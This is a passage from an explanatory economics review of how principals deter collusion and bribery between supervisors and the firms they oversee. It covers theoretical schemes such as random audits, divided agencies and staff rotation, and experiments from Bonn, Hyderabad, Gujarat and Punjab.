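Colluders who keep secrets from each other might still reach a deal by confiding in someone they both trust. Clausen and Stapenhurst (2023), in *Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold ’em Poker*, designed a scheme to withstand this. In their example, a building permit is worth 1 million crowns to a developer, but an inspector has found evidence of endangered species on the site. The government could stop her from selling her silence by paying her just over 1 million to report the evidence, but their scheme, a card game, does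 so for half as much.

The government secretly gives the inspector and the firm each a random number between 0 and 1. If the inspector reports the evidence, both reveal their numbers. The inspector wins just over 1 million if her number is at least twice the firm's, and the firm wins the same amount if its number is at least twice hers. Otherwise neither gets anything. Each wins a quarter of the time, so the government pays out about 500,000 in total on average.

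Suppose that the developer offers a bribe of b million. People with high numbers would rather play for the prize, so let I be the highest number with which the inspector would take the bribe and D the highest with which the developer would still pay it. An inspector who holds I beats a developer who is willing to pay with probability I/(2D), so b has to be more than that. By the same reasoning 1 − b, which is what the developer keeps, must be more than D/(2I). Multiplying the two conditions gives

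b(1 − b) > 1/4

No value of b satisfies this, since b(1 − b) is at most 1/4, which it reaches at b = 1/2. At least one of them therefore always refuses.

A trusted arbitrator, whom Clausen and Stapenhurst call Marta the Mafia, can defeat this version. She looks at both numbers in private. When neither player would win, which happens half of the time, she tells the inspector to hide the evidence and charges the developer 1 million. To stop her, the government draws a third random number, z, and keeps it secret until the end. The inspector now wins if z times her number is at least as large as the developer's, and the developer wins if z times his number is at least as large as hers. The arbitrator can no longer be sure who would win, and getting the players to reveal their numbers truthfully would cost her at least as much as the cover-up is worth. The average payout is still 500,000, and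 Clausen and Stapenhurst prove that no scheme that deters bribes costs less. A later version, *Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026), finds that the game stops bribes whatever procedure the two sides use to negotiate.

The developer receives 250,000 on average when the inspector reports him. That may be tolerable if he merely bought land where rare newts live, but it would be strange to reward a polluter this way. Clausen and Stapenhurst describe a "crooked" version that favours the inspector. If she receives 562,500 on average and he receives 62,500, the offender's reward is smaller, but the government's total payment rises to 625,000. They regard the game mainly as a starting point for thinking about how to weaken coalitions. The game also assumes that the inspector has hard information.

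### Bribes worth tolerating

These schemes are all meant to prevent side payments. Under Tirole's equivalence principle, a principal loses nothing by replacing a bribe with its own payment, provided it knows when the colluders would pay the bribe. In several models, the principal does not know this.

Laffont and Tirole found an exception in their railway example, where the coal shippers who are more expensive to serve can pay the railway to name them as the cheaper group. The cheaper group can respond by paying the railway to tell the truth. Suppose that being named is worth $15 million to either group, that a third of any payment is lost before it reaches the railway, and that lying would cost the railway $4 million in extra effort. The expensive group can get at most $10 million to the railway, so the railway would gain at most $6 million by lying. The cheaper group can match that gain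 by spending $9 million, so the railway tells the truth.

The legislature expects the payment and gives the railway $6 million less. At Laffont and Tirole's cost of taxation, this saves society $7.8 million, so the side payment wastes $1.2 million overall. Tolerating it is worthwhile if the right prices benefit society by over $1.2 million more than the best prices that would give nobody a reason to pay. When the two groups cost almost the same to serve, the benefit is too small, and a single price remains best.

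The legislature cannot make the payment itself because it sees only what the railway announces, while the shippers also know whether the announcement is true. The principle would hold again if the shippers did not know which group was cheaper to serve. Laffont and Tirole mention a cruder exception, in which an interest group can raise money more cheaply than the government can through taxes. It might then make sense to fund the agency's wages through bribes, though they doubt this applies to developed economies.

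In Khalil and colleagues' model, the principal tolerates bribes because rewards for refusing them encourage extortion. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) gives a different reason. Some auditors would never take a bribe, but the principal doesn't know which, so a reward for refusing bribes has to go to all of them, including those who would have refused anyway.

Suppose auditors find proof of inflated costs in 100 projects, each proof saves the government $100,000, and a $60,000 reward is enough to outbid the contractor's bribe. If the government pays the reward, it gets all 100 proofs and keeps $4 million. If it pays no reward and 90 percent of auditors are honest, it gets 90 proofs and keeps $9 million. The reward is worth paying only if the government believes that fewer than 40 percent of auditors are honest. This calculation overstates the benefit of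 tolerating bribes, because contractors will inflate their costs more often if they might get a dishonest auditor. Kofman and Lawarree weigh that loss of deterrence against the cost of the rewards.

Their argument fits the rarity of large bonuses for inspectors better than Tirole's model does. It also implies that a government may be right to leave its auditors' pay unchanged even when it knows that some of them take bribes.

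### Jobs as bribes

Laffont and Tirole list the prospect of a job with a regulated firm as one of the side payments. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argues that this revolving door between agency and industry can also benefit the government. A regulator who hopes to join the industry has a reason to learn about it, and what she learns can make her better at her present job. She may also regulate more aggressively, because catching a firm out shows it how much she knows.

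This is the opposite of J. Ronald Fox's warning that officers who are tough on contractors may damage their second careers. Which effect toughness has depends on why firms hire former officials. It helps an official get hired if firms want her skill, but ruins her chances if they are returning a favour. Firms may well have both motives, so we cannot tell from theory alone how a regulator will behave.

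Che makes a similar case for tolerating some collusion while the regulator is still in office. The regulator has nothing to sell until she investigates the firm, so the hope of a bribe can make her work harder. Since side contracts sometimes fail, the government receives some of what she finds. Suppose an investigation costs her $5,000 worth of effort and turns up proof half the time, the firm will pay $20,000 for her silence, and one deal in three falls through. She expects about $6,700 in bribes, so she investigates, and the government receives proof in one case out of six. If the government pays her a flat salary and prevents all bribery, she has no reason to investigate and it receives none. A bonus would work better, because it would also motivate her and the government would receive all the proof she finds. Che's argument therefore matters most where law or politics rules out bonuses.

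Regulators' prospects of future jobs at the firm may also sustain useful cooperation. In the model in *Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995), the firm has very little incentive to invest when managers' and regulators' terms end together. If their terms overlap and regulators can later work for the firm, each side can respond to how the other has acted, and the firm may perform better.

De Chiara and Schwarz accept that a ban on such jobs has drawbacks, even though it would prevent capture in their model. Firms would lose access to people who understand regulation, and agencies might have to pay more, because some officials accept a low salary now in the hope of a better one later. They recommend restricting these moves only under certain conditions, so that skilled regulators do not always have to give up a career in the industry.

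## Several supervisors, divided agencies and short terms

The schemes described so far keep the same supervisor and change what she or the agent earns. A principal can also change who does the supervising, by adding a second supervisor, splitting the job between two agencies, letting outsiders challenge the result, or replacing supervisors before they and the agent come to trust each other.

### Sending a second auditor

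In the model of *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993), a company's shareholders can have an internal auditor check the manager at no extra cost, but the manager can bribe him. They can also hire an external auditor, who charges a fee and never takes bribes. The paper shows that the best contract may use both auditors and send the external one at random.

In an invented example, a manager gains $100,000 if the internal auditor hides proof of poor work, and the auditor has such proof one year in five. The shareholders could deter a bribe by offering the auditor $100,000 for proof, which would cost them $20,000 a year on average. Alternatively, they could send an external auditor to check a quarter of the reports that clear the manager. If the external auditor always finds hidden proof, the internal auditor's silence is worth only $75,000 to the manager on average. An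 internal auditor who would lose a career worth $300,000 if exposed wants at least $75,000 to stay silent, so neither gains from a deal. At $40,000 per audit, these checks cost $8,000 a year on average. Checking every report that clears the manager would cost $32,000 a year on average, which is more than the $20,000 for rewards.

Random external audits are cheaper than the reward in this example if each one costs less than $100,000. That limit falls if the internal auditor seldom finds proof or has little to lose. If he had nothing to lose, the external auditor would have to follow up every clean report, and would be worth hiring only if each audit cost less than $25,000.

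Punishing the manager more harshly makes the problem worse. If either auditor's proof also led to a $60,000 fine, silence would be worth $160,000 to the manager, and the external auditor would have to follow up 35 percent of clean reports instead of 25 percent. Kofman and Lawarree find that maximum deterrence is undesirable for this reason, even if audits are free and punishments unlimited. They also find that auditors who can take bribes are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

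Once the random audits work, they find nothing, so the shareholders are tempted to skip them and save the fee. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, study a principal who cannot commit to audits in advance. They find that an auditor can be useless if the agent can compromise the auditor's independence fairly easily. Even very stiff penalties for fraud do not then make the auditor worth using, so the principal needs one who is independent.

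### Two supervisors who both take bribes

An incorruptible auditor may not be available. In an early version of *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarrée made the external auditor self-interested too and found that the best contract stayed the same. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), they let two identical, bribable supervisors police each other.

Suppose silence is worth $100,000 to the agent. He needs both supervisors to stay silent, so he can offer each $50,000. If their reports differ, the principal pays the truthful one $60,000 and punishes the liar by more than the equivalent of $50,000. Each supervisor then does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. Since both tell the truth, the principal never pays the reward, and the scheme costs only the second supervisor's wage.

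After a report that clears the agent, the principal might save on wages by sending the second supervisor only half the time. A harsher punishment may not make up for the rarer checks. Suppose the supervisors don't know who went first, and each expects the other to take a bribe. Each then has one chance in three of being second, so with a reward of $90,000, refusing the bribe is worth only $30,000 on average. The agent can afford to pay each supervisor he meets up to about $67,000. The size of the punishment makes no difference because a supervisor whose colleague also takes the bribe is never punished.

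Always telling the second supervisor that he is second doesn't help either. He will demand $90,000, but the first supervisor, who knows that the agent will pay this, will stay silent for almost nothing.

In Kofman and Lawarrée's solution, the principal only sometimes tells the second supervisor that he is second. A supervisor who knows this also knows that his colleague has lied, and he will report the lie unless he gets at least $90,000. The agent finds it unprofitable to offer so much without knowing whether the supervisor has been told. If the principal informs half of the second supervisors, the first one risks exposure one time in four, and a punishment worth more than $210,000 is enough to stop the bribes. As with the random pay described earlier, the principal makes bribery harder by keeping information from the briber.

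They suggest the US tax authority as an application. A congressional committee investigated bribery and cover-ups among the authority's senior managers. It recognised that outside auditors could do little to help, because the law bars staff from releasing tax returns outside the Treasury.

The scheme fails if the supervisors can talk to each other, because they do better by lying together than by both telling the truth. Collusion also becomes more likely if the same people meet repeatedly. Kofman and Lawarrée think that a government or large company can prevent contact by drawing supervisors from a large pool. This may work for routine tax audits, but it would be difficult in a field where only a few inspectors understand the technology and they all know each other.

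### Dividing the evidence

The principal can also have two supervisors examine different things. Laffont and Martimort (1999) argue in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that splitting tasks and information between self-interested regulators can reduce the harm they do.

For example, suppose a utility has two hidden cost advantages, one in its power station and one in its network. Its information rent is $10 million if the legislature has proof of neither, $3 million if it has proof of one, and nothing if it has proof of both. A single regulator can sell her silence for up to $10 million if she has both proofs, or up to $7 million if she has only one. If bribes lose no value on the way, the legislature has to match these sums to get her to report.

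Now suppose one regulator inspects the station and another inspects the network. The station regulator has found proof but doesn't know whether her colleague has. Her silence saves the utility $7 million if he has found nothing, but only $3 million if he has found proof and reports it, so $3 million is the most she can demand and be sure the utility will accept. The same is true for her colleague, so the legislature can outbid the utility with $3 million for each proof. When both regulators have proof, the legislature pays $6 million instead of $10 million. The utility will not help the station regulator find out whether her colleague has proof, because it wants her to believe that he has already cost it most of its rent.

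Splitting the agency saves money only if hiding one fact is worth more when the other is also hidden. If each advantage were worth $5 million regardless of the other, splitting the agency would save nothing. Kofman and Lawarrée call this condition increasing returns from information and attribute it to an earlier version of Laffont and Martimort's paper.

Laffont and Martimort also assume that regulators make only safe demands, which the firm accepts whatever its circumstances. Their result still holds if the firm's preferences or the order of events change, but it fails without this assumption. A bolder station regulator might ask for $7 million and, if the utility refused, hand over the proof and collect her $3 million bonus. She loses nothing by trying in the example, so the saving requires that a rejected demand be dangerous for her, for example because the utility would report her.

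The two regulators must also keep their findings from each other. If they share them and bargain together, they can again demand $10 million when both have proof. But a decision about a power station often depends on the state of the network, so regulators have legitimate reasons to share information. If a government stops them from doing so to prevent collusion, honest officials will sometimes make worse decisions.

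Divided regulation can have other drawbacks too. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) finds that two regulators leave the firm less rent than one would, but also reduce the efficiency of its output. In his model, a government may accept this because it has limited ability to commit to a policy.

Adding agencies also changes the mistakes that honest officials make. *Multiregulation and Development* (2013) distinguishes taking a bad decision from rejecting a good one, and gives the example of US mergers, which the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all contest. Suppose two agencies each clear 10 percent of harmful mergers and block 10 percent of harmless ones. If a merger needs approval from both and their errors are unrelated, together they clear only 1 percent of harmful mergers but block 19 percent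 of harmless ones.

Tirole describes a way to divide oversight that can work even if the two regulators know each other's findings. Public enterprises often answer to a ministry that shares their technical outlook and treats them gently. If an enterprise runs a large deficit, this ministry has to hand control to a stricter finance ministry. The threat of this transfer encourages the enterprise to behave, even though its usual ministry is on its side.

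### Hearings and outside watchdogs

Some people outside government have their own reasons to check a regulator. In the companion paper by Laffont and Tirole, a utility's customers sometimes investigate whether the agency has exaggerated the utility's fixed cost. The agency must announce its intended price at a public hearing, which gives customers a chance to investigate. If they find hard evidence that the agency lied, a court overturns the price and the agency loses its income.

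Suppose that the fixed cost is low half the time, that overturning a lie is worth $10 million to customers and that an investigation costs them $2 million. They will investigate only if at least one in five announcements of a high cost is false. The agency reaches this level by lying in a quarter of the cases where the cost is low. (Laffont and Tirole's own formula does not adjust the odds for the fact that the agency has announced a high cost, and would give 40 percent.)

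The number of investigations needed depends on what the agency stands to lose. If the firm will give the agency $6 million to lie and the agency's income is $2 million, customers have to investigate three quarters of high-cost announcements to make lying unattractive. If the agency's income were $6 million, half would be enough. Paying the agency more therefore reduces the number of investigations needed, but it does not make the agency lie less often.

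A subsidy for customers has the opposite effect. If the government refunds half the cost of an investigation, customers are willing to investigate when one announcement in ten is false, so the agency can lie in only a ninth of low-cost cases. Customers investigate no more often than before. Laffont and Tirole find that such subsidies are worthwhile if taxes do little damage to the economy, but not if the damage is large. They also observe that regulated industries often lobby against these subsidies, as one would expect if the subsidies made collusion harder.

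The government could instead pay professional watchdogs to find the agency's errors, but it would have to set the reward in advance. A reward that suited catching the agency letting a utility overcharge by millions would be far too generous for catching it buying the wrong brand of pencils. Customers need no such reward because they benefit from correcting an overcharge, and benefit more when it is larger. Laffont and Tirole connect this with political scientists' distinction between "police-patrol" oversight, in which Congress looks for violations itself, and "fire-alarm" oversight, in which it relies on citizens and interest groups to complain.

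Firms and agencies can capture watchdogs too. Laffont and Tirole say that this often happens to congressional oversight committees, and they leave open whether customer representatives are harder to capture. They add that public auditors in France may become advocates within the ministry for the state-owned companies they audit. Even independent auditors may lack time or staff. After 1974 the United States audited its government corporations only once every three years, and France's national audit body was seriously understaffed.

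Regulation is expensive even when watchdogs are loyal. In the example, four investigations in five find nothing wrong, and customers buy less electricity than they should because the price has to cover the fixed cost. Courts could encourage more investigations by accepting weaker evidence, but they would then overturn more correct decisions. Laffont and Tirole also construct a case where leaving a monopoly unregulated is better than either form of regulation. Its customers buy the same amount at any price up to a limit, and the firm works hard to cut costs because it keeps all the savings. If taxes do almost no damage, the firm's profit is hardly a loss to society.

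### Moving regulators on

Side contracts depend on trust, so Laffont and Tirole mention moving regulators between jobs often as one way to make trust harder to develop and thus raise the transfer cost λf.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator's silence is worth $3 million a year to a firm, which pays her at the end of each year. The firm keeps its promise only because it wants the arrangement to continue, so it won't pay more than it expects to gain from keeping her trust. If she has a 90 percent chance of staying on each year, the firm expects nine more years of silence and will pay her up to $2.7 million a year. If her chance is 50 percent, it expects only one more year and will pay at most $1.5 million. The legislature can then outbid the firm with a bonus of $1.5 million instead of $2.7 million. In terms of the earlier model, rotation has raised λf from about 0.1 to 1.

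Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, derives capture from repeated dealings of this kind instead of assuming that side contracts bind. This also provides some basis for the transfer costs in earlier models. As an agency ages, its ties with the firm deepen and the threat of capture grows. The legislature responds with tighter rules that leave the agency less discretion. The size of these effects depends on how patient the legislature, the regulator and the firm are, and on what each knows.

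The agency therefore loses its freedom to use its knowledge of the industry as that knowledge grows. Martimort's account fits the common complaint that old agencies become bureaucratic, but so do simpler explanations. For example, an agency may add a rule after each lawsuit or accident and never remove any.

Rotating supervisors prevents deep ties with firms but reduces expertise. In the earlier example where better investigation was worth as much as eliminating bribery, rotation would do more harm than good if it cut the agency's chance of finding proof from 80 percent to less than 50, even if it ended bribery completely.

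A firm may also be able to earn the trust of regulators it has never met. De Chiara and Schwarz point out that when a firm hires a former regulator, everyone can see that it rewards leniency, so her successor can expect the same treatment. A successor cannot see a hidden bribe, so rotation is likely to work better against secret payments than against the promise of a job.

Policies, like officials, can have short terms. Tirole argues that legal limits on how far one administration can bind the next have a benefit because they let a later administration correct policies that resulted from capture. But the same limits also let it reverse good policies. A company deciding whether to build a power station that will last 40 years will hesitate if the next government can cut the price of its electricity as soon as the station is finished.

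### Directions without sizes

The dollar figures in these examples are invented. Under their stated assumptions, the theorems prove that splitting an agency reduces the bonuses it needs and that a larger punishment for the manager increases the bribe he will offer, but they do not measure how large either effect is.

Even the direction of a result can depend on a detail of the model. When Laffont and Tirole made the cost of each unit uncertain instead of the fixed cost, simulations showed that costlier bribery could favour allowing public payments instead of banning them. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, finds that the frequency of audits does not matter if a colluding auditor can only conceal evidence, but does if he can forge it. Kofman and Lawarrée found that no punishment could reliably deter bribes when the principal always or never told the second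 supervisor his position. They call this a "knife-edge result", and it holds only if the reward cannot exceed what the agent stands to lose.

Laffont and Tirole say they do not mean to defend the ban on payments, only to identify conditions that make such a ban more likely. Used this way, the models can help a legislature decide what to find out before it acts, such as whether the two halves of a split agency would share their findings anyway, or how long a new inspector would need to learn the job if inspectors were rotated.

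A legislature cannot learn from the models how common collusion is. The proof that short relationships weaken side contracts holds whether half of an agency's inspectors take favours or none ever have.

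## Experiments with bribed inspectors and auditors

People who pay or take bribes have good reason to hide it, so researchers rarely see a side contract. Economists instead pay students to play firms and officials in a laboratory, where every offer is recorded, or send independent surveyors to repeat the measurements that inspectors have reported.

### A bribery game in Bonn

Tirole assumed that a firm and its supervisor keep their bargain even though no court would enforce it. Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999), in *An Experimental Bribery Game*, tested whether people keep such bargains. In each pair of University of Bonn students, one played a firm and the other a public official for 30 rounds. Players earned an average of about 33 German marks (€17) in an hour and a half, considerably more than a student's usual wage.

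In each round, the firm can offer the official nothing or between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers. If the official accepts, she receives three times what the firm pays. She then chooses between an ordinary decision, which gives each of them 36 talers, and a favour, which gives the firm 56 and her 30. She keeps the bribe whichever she chooses. If she accepts a bribe of 6 talers and does the favour, each of them ends up with 48.

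If both players cared only about money, and knew this of each other, the firm would never offer a bribe. In round 30, the last, the official would keep any bribe and still make the ordinary decision, so the firm wouldn't offer one. The official would then have no future bribes to protect in round 29, so the firm wouldn't offer one then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

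Eighteen pairs played each version of the game. In the simplest version, a favour harmed nobody else. In another, it cost each of the 16 other people in the session 3 talers, a total of 48, which was twice what the pair gained from a 6-taler deal. A harsher version kept this harm and added a 0.3 percent chance, for every accepted bribe, that both players would be discovered, lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, later repeated the harsher version but randomly assigned each firm a new official in every round.

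| Version | Average bribe offered, in talers | Rounds in which the official did the favour |
|---|---|---|
| Favours harm nobody | 4.58 | 64.5% |
| Favours harm others | 4.52 | 65.0% |
| Harm and a risk of discovery | 2.93 | 43.8% |
| Harm, risk and a new partner every round | 1.65 | 14.3% |

Most pairs that stayed together learned to trust each other. When there was no risk of discovery, bribes grew over roughly the first ten rounds and then held steady. Firms paid more after a favour than after an ordinary decision, and officials did more favours for firms that paid well. This supports Tirole's view that repeated dealings and a sense of obligation can enforce corrupt deals in place of a court. Bribes and favours both fell in the last few rounds, so some players had evidently cooperated only while it was profitable.

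The risk of discovery should hardly have mattered to a player maximizing average earnings. A pair that exchanged bribes in all 30 rounds had an 8.6 percent chance of losing everything. A gain of 9.4 percent would have offset that risk, and bribes of 6 talers brought a gain of at least 33 percent. Even so, bribes fell by about a third. When Abbink and colleagues later asked the players to estimate such cumulative risks, nearly all guessed too low, so the players had not overestimated the danger. People may therefore fear exposure more than its average cost warrants, in which case a principal could outbid a bribe for less than the expected penalty would suggest.

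The amounts in the experiment do not apply to real agencies. The experimenters tripled each bribe because a given sum means more to an official than to a large firm. In Laffont and Tirole's model, bribes lose value in transfer, but here the firm pays only a third of a taler for each taler the official receives, so λf is −2/3 if we ignore the fee. A deal would still have been possible without the tripling, since the favour is worth 20 talers to the firm and costs the official 6, but the two sides would have had less to share.

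Most surprisingly, players did not seem to care about harming others. The instructions never mentioned bribery and called the players only "player 1" and "player 2", which might have made the harm easier to ignore. Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt (2002) compared neutral wording with the language of bribery and found no significant difference. They suggested that players recognise the situation anyway. But when Barr and Serra retested both results in *Externality and framing effects in a bribery experiment*, players offered and accepted fewer bribes if the instructions described bribery openly, and were reluctant to offer large bribes once they knew about the harm. Ahloy et al. (2024) add that earlier experiments made the harm certain. Outside the laboratory, harm is often uncertain, and people who want to pay a bribe may persuade themselves that nobody will suffer.

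### Changing partners

When partners changed every round, officials did favours only a third as often as when partners stayed the same. Firms offered nothing in two thirds of the rounds, and officials who did accept a bribe were less likely to return the favour. Because there was less harm, the average player earned 32.2 talers a round instead of 29.6. Each firm met only three different officials, but Abbink did not tell the players this because he wanted them to think the pool was larger.

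This is much purer rotation than any government could manage. A real official stays in a post for months or years, long enough to build some trust. The game also leaves out the main drawback of rotation, the loss of expertise, because choosing between two buttons requires none. Nobody learns what happened in other pairs, so a firm cannot build the public reputation for rewarding leniency that worried De Chiara and Schwarz.

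Later experiments also found that staff rotation reduced the favours officials did in return for bribes, but they differed on whether it reduced the number of bribes firms offered. In *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe* (Fišar, Krčál and colleagues, 2019), accepting a bribe committed officials to returning the favour. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were more likely to keep a stranger's bribe without doing anything in return. German firms expected this and offered fewer and smaller bribes.

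### Letting the person who pays go free

The Bonn games are about collusion, in which both sides gain. Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023) contrast this with what they call harassment bribery, a form of extortion in which an official makes an innocent person pay to avoid an unjust punishment. For cases where officials demand money for services that people are entitled to, the economist Kaushik Basu proposed that the law punish only the official, so that the citizen can pay, get the service and then report him.

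*Letting the Briber Go Free* (Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2013) tested this proposal with 360 students in Hyderabad, India, half playing officials and half citizens. If the official provides the service without asking for a bribe, he and the citizen each earn 500 rupees (about $10). He can instead demand a bribe of up to 200 rupees. A citizen who refuses to pay is left with 50. If she pays, she keeps 450 minus the bribe and he gets 450 plus the bribe, unless the authorities find out. The chance of that is 5 percent if she stays quiet and 40 percent if she reports him. An official who is caught ends up with 200 rupees.

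If the law punishes both sides, a citizen who reports a bribe also risks a fine and loses money on average by reporting. If she is immune and gets her bribe back, reporting a demand for 200 rupees gains her an average of 70 rupees. This also changes the official's incentives, because demanding 200 rupees earns him an average of 627.5 rupees if she pays quietly but only 470 if she reports him, which is less than he would get by being honest.

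The students playing citizens decided in advance how they would respond to every possible demand. Immunity raised the share of responses in which the citizen paid the bribe and reported it from 25 to 59 percent. The share of officials who demanded a bribe fell from 38 to 24 percent, but with only 45 officials in each version, this is a fall from 17 people to 11 and could plausibly be due to chance.

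In another version, an official who escaped conviction after a report could spend 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen. Retaliating gained him nothing, but 44 percent of officials said they would do it. Reporting fell, and 17 officials again demanded bribes. In the last version, officials could still retaliate, and citizens no longer got their bribes back. Citizens reported about as rarely as when they had no immunity, yet only 12 officials demanded a bribe. The number fell even though citizens had less reason to report, which shows how noisy results from such small groups are.

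In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, informants keep quiet because they fear the agent will retaliate, even though retaliating would also hurt the agent. That fear would have been reasonable in Hyderabad.

Most officials in every version of the experiment asked for no bribe, although in three of the four versions demanding the maximum would have earned them more on average. Kofman and Lawarree's argument for tolerating some bribery depends on some supervisors being honest in this way. However, the instructions explicitly mentioned bribes, and students who know that researchers will read their answers may behave better than they would in office.

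By contrast, immunity for bribers seems to encourage collusion. Abbink and colleagues cite an experiment by Engel, Görg and Yu in which punishing only the official led to more corrupt deals. One likely reason is that an immune briber can threaten to report an official who takes the money and does nothing, which makes the side contract easier to enforce. A legislature would therefore need to know which kind of bribery it faces before changing the law.

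None of these games includes a principal, so nobody depends on the official for information or can adjust her pay to compete with the bribe. The games therefore test whether side contracts hold, but not whether a collusion-proof scheme would prevent them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to the theory. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have had to send the state's pollution control board a yearly report by an outside auditor, who measures their pollution on three visits. The board is the principal, the auditor is the supervisor, and the plant, which chose and paid the auditor, is the agent.

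Plants in the study paid their auditors an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system for two years. Their sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and made these changes for the other 233:

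- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

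Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors placed 73 percent of the plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent in the rechecks. If the plants had really been aiming for that range, the rechecks would have clustered there too. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

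The new rules cut this kind of false report by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new rules placed 39 percent of plants just under the particulate limit, while the rechecks found 14 percent there.

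The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, mainly because they had cleaned up their waste water. This estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings lowers it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings are genuine because the plants had a history of violations.

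Almost all the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. More truthful reports made a difference where the board was likely to act on them. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases where the plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where the plant exceeded it tenfold.

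### Matching the reform to the theory

In Gujarat, assigning auditors at random removed the threat of dismissal that sustains collusion in Acemoglu's model. Paying them from a central fund stopped plants from making the ordinary fee conditional on a clean report, which had been the easiest way to reward an auditor. A plant would now have to pay a separate, illegal bribe, which in Laffont and Tirole's terms raises the transfer cost.

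The rechecks resemble the random external audits that Kofman and Lawarree propose. They also raise q, the chance of catching a lie in Ortner and Chassang's model, while a higher fee raises w, the income that a dishonest auditor stands to lose. The product qw deters the auditor, so a raise without rechecks should achieve nothing. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from hospitals in Buenos Aires, where Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption in purchasing only when an audit was reasonably likely.

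The higher fee probably did little to raise w in Gujarat. It was on average 21,000 rupees more than the old one, but an auditor who had been inventing readings would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly. The increase may mainly have made honest work affordable.

The accuracy bonus resembles Tirole's reward for evidence, but it pays for correct readings rather than bad news. An auditor therefore cannot earn it by exaggerating a clean plant's pollution, and it gives him no new reason to extort money. However, the gap between the highest and lowest fee was only 17,500 rupees ($350) per audit, and a plant that might lose its electricity surely has more than that at stake. The bonus alone could satisfy the coalition incentive constraint only if most of any bribe's value were lost in transferring it to the auditor.

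The experiment does not show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. With a central fund but no random assignment of auditors, for example, a plant could still look for a lenient one.

Reported pollution under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also learned then how their first-year readings had scored, which could have contributed to the rise. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately soon after a surprise recheck, which suggests that rechecks improve accuracy even without the new rules.

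The trial covered one state and lasted two years. The colleges that did the rechecks were also supervisors, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors might have found ways to reward them over a longer period. No one measured bribes. The rechecks should have raised the price of a false report, so the auditors who kept lying may have earned more from it than before. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from one of the trial's funders, describes how the researchers took their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. That shows official interest, but the trial would have to be repeated elsewhere to show whether the reform works under a board less willing to punish.

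### Sending inspectors more often

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports an experiment run alongside the audit trial in which the board's own inspectors visited some plants more often. These plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking the rules. But their average pollution did not fall significantly, and the board did not impose costly penalties on them more often.

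The researchers attribute this to how the plants were chosen. When inspectors chose for themselves, they tended to visit plants they suspected of extreme pollution, whereas the extra visits went to plants chosen at random. Laffont and Tirole's legislature limits discretion to prevent capture, but these inspectors were using theirs at least partly for the public's benefit. Replacing their judgement with a fixed schedule would have lost useful information.

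### Paying tax collectors by results in Punjab

A reward for honesty that is too small to prevent a bribe can still make the bribe larger. Suppose a property owner owes $100 in tax, and the collector can record the property so that only $40 is due. If the collector earns a flat salary, the false record costs him nothing and saves the owner $60. If they split the saving equally, the bribe is $30. Now suppose the government pays the collector 30 percent of whatever he collects. The false record then costs him $18 in commission. The owner has to make up that loss, and they split the remaining $42, so the bribe rises to $39 while the government still collects $40.

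The commission changes the outcome only if collusion has other costs. Suppose the owner and the inspector value the risk of exposure at $45. Under a flat salary, colluding saves $60 in tax and leaves them $15 to share. With the commission, their costs rise to $63, which exceeds the tax saved, so the owner pays the full $100.

*Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2016) reports both outcomes from an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. The province's urban property tax department is divided into 482 areas, each with a team of three officials. For two years, each team in 218 randomly chosen areas shared an average of 30 percent of what it collected above a benchmark based on past revenue. Many officials at least doubled their salaries.

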